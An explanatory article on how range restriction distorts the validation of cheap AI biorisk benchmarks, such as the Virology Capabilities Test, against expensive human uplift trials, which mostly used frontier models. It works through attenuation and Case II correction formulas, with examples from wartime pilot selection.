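# Range restriction in validating AI capability proxies against anchor studies of frontier models

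## Cheap proxies, expensive anchor studies and why the anchors are all strong models

Range restriction is a statistical problem that arises when a sample covers less of a variable's range than the population it is used to draw conclusions about. Psychologists who study hiring have dealt with it for decades, because employers can observe job performance only in the applicants they hired. The problem now affects AI safety testing too. Developers want to know whether a model's score on a cheap test predicts how much the model would help a person do something dangerous. The studies that could settle this are expensive, and almost all of them have used the strongest models of their day.

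Most of the evidence comes from biology. Running a large language model (LLM) through a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, costs little. One widely used benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous-capability scores, each VCT question describes an experimental scenario, often with an image, and the model must say what went wrong or what to do next. A benchmark score is a proxy, a cheap and repeatable measurement used in place of an outcome that is expensive to measure. Here that outcome is uplift, the change in what people achieve when they have access to a model, compared with a control group that does not. An anchor study measures uplift directly, usually in a randomised trial.

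### From a score to a claim of inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. An inability argument is the part that claims the model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Suppose a new model scores 0.10 on the VCT. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a human expert average of 0.222. The developer reasons that practical troubleshooting is a serious obstacle for an untrained person, that the model knows less about it than the experts do, and that a novice with the model would therefore get little further than a novice with a search engine. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, defends this use of benchmarks. It argues that if a model does badly even though the testers tried hard to get its best performance, that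 is some evidence against a corresponding real-world risk.

Developers do make claims of this sort, but sometimes find that they cannot. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the uplift for people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons "to be limited". The company could not reach that conclusion for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is Anthropic's label for the protections it applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons.

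Whether a model's score predicts a novice's success is an empirical question that inspecting the benchmark can't settle. Anthropic has likewise said about its own testing that quiz performance is not enough, and that evaluations need to compare real people who use the model with others who have only the internet.

The largest trial of this kind shows how far proxy scores and anchor results can diverge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, 77 with the leading models of mid-2025 and 76 with the internet alone. They had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the VCT, on which leading models were already beating experts. Among the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

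Expert judgement would not have filled the gap. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the results before they came in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast for the group with models was 27%, and the virologists forecast 40%.

A model that scores high but provides little uplift is a false alarm. An inability argument fails in the opposite case, where a model scores poorly but still helps people, and SecureBio rightly stresses that this mistake is far more serious. Hong and colleagues' trial provides little evidence about this case because they had no reason to include a weak model. Yet a developer needs that evidence to set a cut-off. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want every model report to state which evaluation results would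 "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. Without some knowledge of how scores translate into outcomes, a developer can only guess where to set that threshold.

### The statistical terms, worked through on three models

Three models from Anthropic's trials form a small anchor set, since each has both a proxy score and an anchor-study outcome. *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants in a virology uplift trial averaged 5.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. For the proxy, VCT, the summary gives scores of 0.483 for Opus 4.6 and 0.574 for Mythos Preview, and TakeOverBench lists 48% for Opus 4.5.

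The standard deviation measures how widely numbers scatter around their average. Computing it means squaring each number's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing the sum by one less than the count, and taking the square root. The standard deviation is 0.053 for the three VCT scores and 1.15 for the three failure counts.

The regression slope is the steepness of the straight line that best fits the points. It gives the average change in the outcome when the proxy rises by one unit. Here it is about −19, or about 1.9 fewer failures for every 0.10 gained on the VCT.

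The validity coefficient is the correlation between proxy score and outcome across models. It runs from −1 to 1 and has no units. With b for the slope, s_x for the standard deviation of the proxy and s_y for that of the outcome:

r = b × s_x / s_y = −19.2 × 0.0534 / 1.153 ≈ −0.89

The sign is negative only because failures are bad. If the outcome is failures avoided, the coefficient is 0.89.

That result means almost nothing here, though it would be excellent for a hiring test. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have nearly the same VCT score but differ by a whole failure, so the position of the line depends on Mythos Preview alone. Without it, the slope changes sign. The calculation also assumes that the people who worked with each model were equally skilled.

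The reference population is all the models the claim should apply to, such as every model, including small and old ones, that a developer might want to clear on a benchmark score. The restriction ratio, u, is the standard deviation of the proxy in the anchor set divided by its standard deviation in the reference population. Suppose the VCT scores in the reference population had a standard deviation of, say, 0.15. Then u would be 0.053 / 0.15, or about 0.35, and its inverse, U, would be about 2.8. When u is well below 1, the correlation among the anchors will usually understate the correlation in the reference population.

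### The published studies

The RAND Corporation published one of the first trials, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), in which teams of three played attackers and wrote plans that experts scored. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed within days. In that trial, individuals answered written questions in sessions of up to five hours. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) was a later pilot of physical laboratory work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in a biological laboratory.

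Anthropic has reported the most uplift trials of any developer. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed only one trial, Anthropic's, though it left out OpenAI's study of January 2024. Anthropic has since reported a virology uplift trial alongside the benchmark results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and two uplift trials in its card for Opus 4.6.

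| Study | Models | Participants | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Two unnamed LLMs of summer 2023 | 15 teams of three; 12 in the main comparison | Viability of a written plan, 9-point scale | 0.22 points lower with an LLM (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Accuracy of written answers, 10-point scale | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students; neither significant |
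| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | ChatGPT o1 | 10 | Completion of a three-day laboratory task at the first attempt | 3 of 5 with the model, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 153 | Completion of three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without (p = 0.759) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | 57 | Accuracy on eight benchmarks | From about 5% to over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
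| Anthropic, planning trials, 2025 | Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Rubric score for a written plan | "Notable uplift", in Zhang and colleagues' description |
| Anthropic, virology trial, from *Section 2* | Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | – | Average critical failures | 5.6, 6.6 and 4.3 |
| Anthropic, catastrophic-scenario trial, from *Section 2* | Claude Mythos Preview | – | Expert judgement of plans | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

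Few of the null results are evidence of no effect. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the RAND and OpenAI studies are too limited to be treated as conclusive. Mouton and colleagues themselves concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had an LLM. In the larger laboratory trial, success rates were numerically higher with models on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

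### Why the anchors are strong models

Money is the most obvious reason. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a well-powered uplift study costs millions. Running a finished benchmark on one more model costs a fraction of what it took to build. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each of 153 people, or nearly 24,000 participant-hours. Their power calculation called for about 75 people per arm, based on assumptions about success rates that turned out to be far too optimistic. At that size, a trial with ten models in separate arms and one shared control group would need 825 people. SecureBio expects that researchers might repeat a good uplift study every year, but not for every model release or even every generation.

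A safety team that can run only one trial a year will run it on the newest models, which is the right choice for its purposes. If the strongest available models give novices no measurable help, weaker ones presumably give none either. A null result for a model two generations old would give no reassurance about the next release. Trials in system cards select for new models by design, because they assess the model that the company is about to release.

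Some researchers also updated their set of models during data collection. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the companies released them, and Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through. Hong and colleagues chose their models by benchmark performance, so they selected the anchor set on the proxy itself, which affects the choice of correction formula.

Researchers also can't easily fill in the lower end afterwards, because developers withdraw old models from their services and a study usually can't add them later. Benchmarks get replaced too. SecureBio notes that they tend to last a few model generations before scores bunch at the top and a harder one is needed. Successive benchmarks can be linked if they share some models, but a model that was withdrawn before the new benchmark arrived will never have a score on it. Models with downloadable weights are an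 exception, since anyone who kept a copy can still test them, but none of the studies in the table set out to do this with a weak one.

Taken together, the studies in the table cover a very wide range of capability, from the unnamed models of 2023 to Mythos Preview in 2026. GPT-4 was a leading model when OpenAI ran its trial but would rank far down any list of models today. If every study had measured the same thing, the anchors would hardly be restricted in range.

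### Different outcomes, and several models at once

The anchor studies measured different outcomes, and the two largest recent ones show how much this matters. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave novices many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. A given model has the same VCT score in both studies, but that score corresponds to a completion rate slightly below the control group's in the first and a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer in the second. The VCT can therefore be valid only for a particular outcome, not for "biological uplift" in general.

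Moreover, Zhang and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy as their outcome, so correlating benchmark scores with it comes close to correlating a test with itself. Even so, the models' own scores differed from those of the novices who used them, and not in a consistent direction. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the best model working alone scored 0.605 and novices with models scored 0.422. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the order was reversed, with 0.211 for the best model alone and 0.278 for novices with models. If a proxy can be this far off when the person and the model answer the same questions, we should expect it to track laboratory work less closely.

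The outcomes also differ in whether they reflect the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. Some of Mouton and colleagues' teams used a model that refused many of their detailed questions, whereas OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, and Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers off. The same model could produce quite different outcomes with and without safeguards, with no change in its benchmark score.

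The question being studied also changes as models improve. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. The company has therefore shifted its attention to whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. The reviewers urge it to scale up evaluations with human participants. If it does, the new trials will probably recruit different people for different tasks, so their results will not extend the series on novices.

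The second difficulty is that some participants had access to several models. In Hong and colleagues' trial, they could switch freely between three companies' products or use them side by side. The trial therefore has one outcome but no single proxy score to compare it with. An analyst could take the highest score among the available models, the average, or an average weighted by how much text each model handled, and each choice would give a different proxy score. Comparing participants by the models they preferred would not solve the problem, because people chose for themselves and their choices may be related to skill or persistence. How heavily people used the models did not clearly predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check. Zhang and colleagues defend the mixed design as realistic, since a malicious user would also consult more than one model. That is a fair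 point for estimating risk, but the design is a serious handicap for validating a proxy.

Mouton and colleagues did assign one model per team. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points below them, but neither difference was significant. They withheld the models' names, so readers can't look up benchmark scores for either. The largest group of named models in the table with separate results on a common outcome is the three Claude models from the worked example.

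### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio has nonetheless proposed using "correlates of uplift" to get more out of such studies. The idea comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured feature of the immune response that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will work in patients. The AI equivalent would be a benchmark result that tracks the results of uplift trials. A small number of careful trials could then anchor a much larger and cheaper monitoring programme, with the benchmarks rerun on every new model before and after release.

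Under the proposal, researchers first read trial participants' conversations with the models and mark where a model's advice got someone past an obstacle and where it failed to. They then look for benchmark tasks that test the same obstacles, and write new ones where none exist. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake and another did not, the first should also do better on the corresponding tasks. Finally, the researchers check whether the size of the difference in uplift between two models, or two generations of models, matches the difference in their benchmark results.

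The first part is feasible with existing data. Hong and colleagues logged what participants typed and report one task on which models frequently gave wrong answers to specific technical questions. A benchmark built from those questions could test whether later models still get them wrong, but not whether the novices would have finished the task with the right answers, because they may have met other obstacles later.

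The comparison of sizes amounts to estimating a regression slope, which requires a separate outcome for each model. SecureBio considers Hong and colleagues' trial the only one so far that is large enough, but everyone in its treatment group had access to all the models. A second large trial with newer models would bring the total to two data points, both near the top of the range, while the monitoring would have to cover every model that a developer wants to clear.

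## What a narrow range of models does to the correlation and to the slope

Suppose developers ran ten large uplift trials, each with a different model, and all ten models were among the strongest of their time. Even if the benchmark were a very good proxy, the correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the trial results would probably be low. The regression slope would be right on average but have a wide margin of error.

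### Deriving the lower correlation

The derivation assumes that the average outcome for models with a proxy score of x lies on a straight line, a + bx, and that the scatter around this line has the same standard deviation, s_e, at every score. The scatter comes from everything that affects the outcome but that the proxy doesn't measure, such as how clearly a model explains a procedure or how skilled the participants in its trial were.

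How researchers chose the anchors also matters. In direct selection, they choose models by proxy score alone, for example by taking every model above a cut-off, roughly as Hong and colleagues did.

The algebra is easiest with variances (squared standard deviations), because the variances of unrelated quantities add up. Outcomes differ partly because the models have different scores and partly because of the scatter:

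s_y² = b²s_x² + s_e²

If we measure the proxy and the outcome in units of their standard deviations in the reference population, s_x and s_y both equal 1 in that population. The validity coefficient, b × s_x / s_y, then reduces to b, so the slope equals the reference population's correlation, ρ. The variance of the scatter is then 1 − ρ².

Now drop every model except the anchors. The standard deviation of their proxy scores is u, the restriction ratio. Picking models by score changes neither the average outcome at a given score nor the scatter around it, so the slope is still ρ and the variance of the scatter is still 1 − ρ². The variance of the outcome falls to ρ²u² + 1 − ρ². With these values, the validity coefficient becomes

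r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If a proxy correlates at 0.80 with the outcome across all models, and the anchors' proxy scores have 0.3 of the full standard deviation, the correlation among the anchors is (0.80 × 0.3) / √(1 − 0.80² + 0.24²) = 0.24 / 0.646, or 0.37. The share of the outcome's variance that the proxy accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 64% to 14%.

The correlation falls because selection narrows the spread of scores more than the spread of outcomes. The anchors' scores have 70% less spread than the full population's, but their outcomes have only 35% less, because most of the remaining variation in outcomes is scatter, which selection doesn't reduce.

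An equivalent form of the equation is easier to remember:

r / √(1 − r²) = u × ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

Each side is a signal-to-noise ratio: the spread of the outcomes that the line predicts, divided by the spread of the misses. In the example the ratio is 1.33 for all models and 0.40 for the anchors, which is exactly 0.3 times as much. (Solving the same equation for ρ gives the standard correction formula, the subject of the next section.)

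| Correlation across all models | u = 0.7 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Range restriction reduces the correlation proportionally more for weak proxies than for strong ones. At u = 0.3, a correlation of 0.90 falls to almost three fifths of its original value, and a correlation of 0.40 falls to about a third. Mild restriction reduces the correlation only slightly, and a perfect proxy's correlation would not change because there would be no scatter.

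The formula agrees well with simulated data. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, generated 5,000 pairs of test scores and performance ratings with a correlation of 0.60. When they kept only the top half of test scores, the correlation dropped to 0.398. The top half of a normal distribution has 0.603 of the full standard deviation, so the formula gives 0.41, and the small difference is sampling noise.

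A restriction ratio of 0.3 is severe by the standards of hiring. For a normal distribution, Dunbar and Linn list a ratio of 0.515 when an employer takes the top 30% of applicants and 0.371 when it takes the top 5%. A ratio of 0.3 would require taking only about the top 1%. But model scores need not be normally distributed. If they were spread evenly from lowest to highest, the standard deviation would be proportional to the width of the range, and taking the top 30% of models would give a ratio of 0.3. With the spread assumed in the earlier worked example, the three Claude models had a ratio of about 0.35, so 0.3 is plausible for anchor studies.

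Direct selection also distorts comparisons between proxies. Dunbar and Linn give an example of two tests that correlate with performance at 0.50 and 0.45. If an employer selects the top 10% of applicants on the better test, its correlation with performance in that group is only 0.23, while the other test's is 0.31. Anyone who saw only these people would prefer the wrong test. The same thing could happen if researchers picked models by their VCT scores and then asked which of several benchmarks best tracks uplift. Selection would lower the VCT's correlation with uplift more than the other benchmarks', so one of them could correlate more strongly in the sample without being a better proxy.

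### The slope keeps its value but loses precision

The derivation held the slope and the scatter fixed, and the intercept a stays the same too. The anchors lie on the same line as all the other models, only bunched together at one end. Dunbar and Linn's simulation shows this as well, since the regression line after selection on the test was the same as before. (Selection on the outcome, or on a third variable related to it, does change the slope, which a later section takes up.)

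Suppose again that VCT scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 in the reference population, and that the average number of critical failures in a virology trial has a standard deviation of 2. If the correlation between VCT scores and failures avoided is 0.80, the slope in natural units is 0.80 × 2 / 0.15, or about 10.7, which means 1.07 fewer failures for every 0.10 gained on the VCT. The scatter around the line is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 failures. The slope and scatter are the same for the full population and for anchors whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.045.

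What changes is how precisely researchers can estimate the slope. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample of models to the next, is

SE(b) = s_e / (s_x × √(n − 1))

where n is the number of models. Narrowing the range multiplies s_x by u and so multiplies the standard error by 1/u. With u = 0.3, it becomes 3.3 times as large for the same number of models. Ten models from the full range would give a slope of about 1.07 failures per 0.10, with a standard error of 0.27. The figure for ten strong models would be 1.07 on average, with a standard error of 0.89. Two standard errors on either side of this estimate run from −0.7 to 2.8, so the data would be compatible with a proxy that is worthless and with one more than twice as informative as it really is.

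More models could make up for the narrow range, but it would take about 100 instead of ten. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n − 1, so reducing it by a factor of 3.3 takes 11 times as many models. Uplift trials are too expensive for anyone to do that. Adding a few weak models would help far more. The narrow range harms the intercept estimate even more than the slope estimate, because a VCT score of zero is far below any anchor's score.

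A wider range makes the slope estimate more precise but can inflate the correlation. If researchers ran trials only on the strongest and weakest models, the restriction ratio would rise above 1, which Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, call range enhancement. Keeping the top and bottom fifths of a normal distribution multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.5, which turns a correlation of 0.50 into 0.65. The slope would still be right, and its standard error would be about a third smaller than with the same number of models drawn at random. This design is efficient if the relation is a straight line, but researchers could not check whether it is without models in the middle.

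### Why a low correlation does not prove that a proxy is useless

On the line above, participants working with a model that scores 0.50 on VCT would make about 4.3 fewer critical failures than those working with a model that scores 0.10. That difference is more than three times the scatter of 1.2, so the proxy would rarely put these two models in the wrong order. The same benchmark would be much less reliable at ordering two anchors whose scores differ by 0.045, one standard deviation within the anchor set, because their expected outcomes differ by only about half a failure, less than half the scatter.

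If scores and outcomes both follow normal distributions, the higher-scoring of two randomly drawn models also has the better outcome about 80% of the time when the correlation is 0.80 and 62% of the time when it is 0.37, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Which correlation matters depends on the claim. To argue that a weak model provides less uplift than the frontier models in the trials, a developer needs the proxy to distinguish models that differ widely in capability. If the developer instead wants to know whether its next frontier model will be slightly more dangerous than the last, the proxy has to distinguish models of similar capability. The low correlation among strong models is then the relevant figure, and dismissing it as an artefact would be a mistake.

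Psychologists have had a similar dispute about pilot selection. As Carretta and Ree recount, Damos argued in 1996 that range restriction was a "red herring" as an explanation for the low validity of pilot selection tests. She pointed out that airlines will never test a completely unrestricted population, because they first screen candidates on background and experience. Carretta and Ree answer that the right comparison is with the people who apply, who are more varied than those who get in. Both sides have a point, and their positions are close. The population should be the one in which somebody will use the test. For an inability argument, that means all the models a developer might want to clear, which vary more than the anchors do.

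A low correlation doesn't show that the proxy is good either. An excellent proxy would produce a correlation of 0.37 among the anchors at u = 0.3, but a mediocre proxy would produce the same correlation in an unrestricted sample. The slope is a better guide in principle, since a worthless proxy has a slope of zero in any range, but ten strong models leave the slope too uncertain to distinguish a good proxy from a bad one. A narrow range is a reason to withhold judgement, and a developer who uses it to excuse every disappointing result could never discover that a benchmark doesn't work.

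### The pilots admitted regardless of their scores

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces found a way to observe the whole range directly. Their psychologists tested aspiring pilots and combined the results into a pilot stanine, a score from 1 to 9. *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) describes how candidates first had to pass a general qualifying examination, which rejected between 25% and 50% of applicants at different times. The required stanine then rose until it excluded about 70% of the new trainees who took the aptitude tests. As a result, the psychologists had flight training records only for men with high scores.

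The psychologists already had formulas to correct for this. Robert L. Thorndike, who wrote the chapter on the experiment in DuBois's volume, says they wanted real data anyway, mainly because actual results are more convincing than calculations, particularly to laymen, and because statisticians ought to check the assumptions behind their corrections. The psychologists were also unsure how to handle several rounds of selection in a row.

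In the summer and autumn of 1943, about ten examining boards recruited volunteers aged 18 to 27 by offering them the chance to skip a college programme and start flying sooner. The boards accepted men regardless of their scores on the qualifying examination, as long as they passed the physical and had no criminal record. About 42% of the 1,311 men accepted had scored below the pass mark. They took the same aptitude tests as everyone else, but the psychologists left the stanines off their service records so that instructors would not see them. The men trained alongside ordinary cadets, and only 20% earned their wings.

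A postwar Army Air Forces research volume compares the tests' validity in the whole group with their validity among the men who would have qualified under the end-of-war standards. To qualify, a man had to pass the examination and reach a pilot stanine of 7. The outcome was whether he completed training.

| Predictor | Whole group | Men who would have qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
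| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Carretta and Ree, who retell the study from Thorndike's 1949 account, put the whole group at 1,036 men. The final standards would have excluded about 87% of them, leaving around 135.

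If the psychologists had seen only those 135, the pilot stanine, by far the best predictor, would have looked worse than two of the tests they could have used instead. Complex Coordination would have seemed useless or even slightly harmful, although it correlated at 0.40 with success in the whole group. According to the volume, the stanine's correlation with success fell by more than 0.40, while the correlations fell by about 0.30 on average for the tests with weight in the pilot score and about 0.15 for the other tests. In Dunbar and Linn's example with two tests, the measure used for selection also lost the most validity.

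The result fits the attenuation formula only roughly. Keeping the top 13% of a normal distribution gives a restriction ratio of about 0.43, which would reduce a correlation of 0.64 to 0.34, but the observed value was 0.18. Chance could account for much of the gap, since the standard error is around 0.1 with 135 men and a pass-or-fail outcome, and the volume calls the figures for the smaller group somewhat unstable. The qualified men had also passed a second test, so selection on the stanine was not the only restriction. The psychologists also used biserial correlations, which treat passing and failing as either side of a cutoff on a normally distributed skill, but the volume points out that skill can't be normally distributed both before and after a valid selection. The main finding still holds, because a fall from 0.64 to 0.18 is far too large to be an artifact of the calculation.

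Larger samples show the decline more smoothly. Held and Foley (1994), as summarised by Carretta and Ree, used test scores from 147,288 US Navy enlistees and tightened the selection in steps, from everyone to the top tenth. The validity of the aptitude scores fell at each step.

To settle the question by observation in the pilot study, the Air Forces had to give training places to hundreds of men whom they expected to fail, and most of them did. An AI uplift trial would similarly have to include models that researchers expect to be no help. This would be safer, since a useless model endangers nobody, but one model's uplift trial costs much more than one pilot's record.

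### What happens when researchers compare benchmarks with each other

For AI models, the clearest evidence on range comes from studies of whether benchmarks agree. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) analysed more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, using results up to January 2024. A later version, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

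Perlitz and colleagues measured agreement mainly with Kendall's tau, which compares how two benchmarks rank the same models. Tau is 1 if the benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order, −1 if they reverse every pair, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. It is usually lower than an ordinary correlation, by about 0.2 in their data, so a tau of 0.3 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of a little under 0.5.

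The most useful test compared sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in places 3 to 7, with sets of the same size drawn at random from the whole list. Agreement was lower among the neighbours, and the gap was widest for the smallest sets. Sample size can't explain the difference, since the sets being compared were equally large. The attenuation formula predicts this pattern, because a smaller set of neighbours covers a narrower range of scores.

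They also ranked models by Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between pairs of answers, and looked at the top 5, 10 and 15. The Arena's agreement with three other benchmarks changed with the number of models included. They conclude that two benchmarks can agree well across a wide range of models but poorly on the best few, and that benchmarks almost never agree about the top three. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with neighbours, because going from 15 models to 5 reduces the sample size as well as the range.

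When Perlitz and colleagues split the models into tiers, tau was just below 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. The higher agreement in the bottom tier is consistent with range restriction, because scores there were much more spread out than in the other tiers. But the spread of scores doesn't explain why agreement was lower in the middle than at the top, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from that difference.

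Another suggested explanation is that the benchmarks are unreliable. If a benchmark can't consistently separate its own top three models, other benchmarks can't be expected to agree with it about them. This explanation overlaps with range restriction, because random error is part of the scatter, which stays the same size while the real differences between models shrink. Developers can reduce random error by adding questions or repeating runs, but repetition won't make two benchmarks agree if they measure different abilities. Running the same benchmark twice on models of similar ability, with different questions each time, would show how much of the disagreement is random error.

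Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole spectrum, and reporting agreement for narrow and wide sets separately. In their analysis, choosing models this way cut the standard deviation of the agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.20. This is sound advice, and it adds almost no work for benchmark developers because most of them test that many models anyway. Researchers who run uplift trials can't follow it, but they can report how wide their range of models was.

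Newer data show a similar pattern. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks from its public database and found a median of 0.73. It included only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others. Correlations between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, were nearly as high as those between benchmarks of the same kind.

Epoch AI cautions that these numbers depend heavily on the range of models. General capability rises with release date and with the computing power used in training, so models from very different years will rank the same way on almost any test. Its example of a wide range is METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI models can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Its example of a narrow range is Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well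 models follow long stories, which covers only models released since December 2024. METR's time horizons will tend to correlate highly with other benchmarks that span many years, while Fiction.liveBench might not, even if it is just as good a test.

High correlations can also be hard to interpret. If everything improves together over six years, a biology benchmark will correlate strongly with laboratory uplift across models from those years, but so will a coding benchmark. Perlitz and colleagues likewise distinguish between strong models being strong at many tasks and two benchmarks measuring the same thing. This may not matter much for an inability argument about an ordinary model, because a model that is generally far behind the frontier is probably far behind on biology too. The argument is much less safe for a model trained specifically on biological data. Its general capability no longer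 indicates its biological capability, so a correlation that is high because of six years of general progress provides little evidence about it.

These results all compare benchmarks with other benchmarks and include no anchor outcome, so the median of 0.73 does not estimate how well any benchmark predicts uplift. The figure for uplift is probably lower, partly because each trial measures a model's effect on a limited number of people. With 77 participants and a completion rate of about 5%, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

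Such noise lowers the correlation by a larger proportion when the range is narrow. In the main example, suppose chance differences between trials add as much variance to the outcome as the existing scatter. The correlation across all models would fall from 0.80 to 0.69, a loss of about a seventh. Among the anchors it would fall from 0.37 to 0.27, a loss of more than a quarter.

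## Correcting when the anchors were chosen on the proxy score

If researchers chose the anchors by proxy score alone, they can invert the attenuation formula to calculate the correlation in a wider population from the restriction ratio and the correlation among the anchors. Choosing that population is much harder than doing the calculation, because AI models have no equivalent of the applicant pool in a hiring study. The result depends heavily on which population they choose.

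### The Case II formula

Psychologists call the standard correction Thorndike's Case II. Robert L. Thorndike, who described the wartime pilot experiment, set out three correction formulas in his 1949 book *Personnel Selection*. Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, trace Case II back to a 1903 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, who was studying how natural selection changes the variability and correlation of organs. It is by far the most widely used correction, according to Le and Schmidt (2006) in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*. The formula is

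ρ = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the anchors and ρ is the corrected correlation. U is the inverse of the restriction ratio, 1/u.

The formula follows from the signal-to-noise ratio in the previous section. Restricting the range multiplies that ratio by u, so undoing the restriction multiplies it by U:

ρ / √(1 − ρ²) = U × r / √(1 − r²)

Squaring both sides and solving for ρ² gives U²r² / (1 − r² + U²r²). Case II is the square root of this expression, with the same sign as r.

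In the earlier example, the correlation was 0.37 among anchors whose proxy scores had 0.3 times the standard deviation of the full set of models, so U is 1/0.3, or 3.33. The numerator is 0.37 × 3.33 = 1.23. The denominator is √(1 + r²(U² − 1)) = √(1 + 0.137 × 10.1) = 1.54. The corrected correlation is 1.23 / 1.54 = 0.80, which matches the correlation across all models that the example started from.

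Small correlations grow almost in proportion to U, while large ones level off as they approach 1. In an example from Brown and colleagues, selection has halved the standard deviation, and the correction raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.53. A correlation of zero stays at zero, and a negative one becomes more negative, so a proxy whose correlation has the wrong sign looks worse after correction.

The formula also works for range enhancement, where U is below 1 and the correction lowers the correlation. Carretta and Ree cite a 2005 paper by Preacher and colleagues that makes this point about studies of extreme groups, although Preacher's team had found no examples of anyone applying the correction to such studies.

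U is convenient for AI developers because they can calculate it from proxy scores alone, without running an uplift trial on a weak model.

### Noise in the trial results

Case II corrects only for range restriction. In the last example of the previous section, chance differences between trials lowered the correlation among the anchors from 0.37 to 0.27. Case II turns 0.27 into 0.69, which is the correct figure for how well the proxy would predict the results of equally noisy trials across all models. But a developer wants to know how well the proxy predicts uplift itself.

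The usual remedy is to divide the correlation by the square root of the outcome's reliability, the share of the variance in measured outcomes that reflects real differences between models. The reliability among the anchors in the example is 0.54. Dividing 0.27 by √0.54 gives 0.37, and applying the Case II correction to that gives 0.80.

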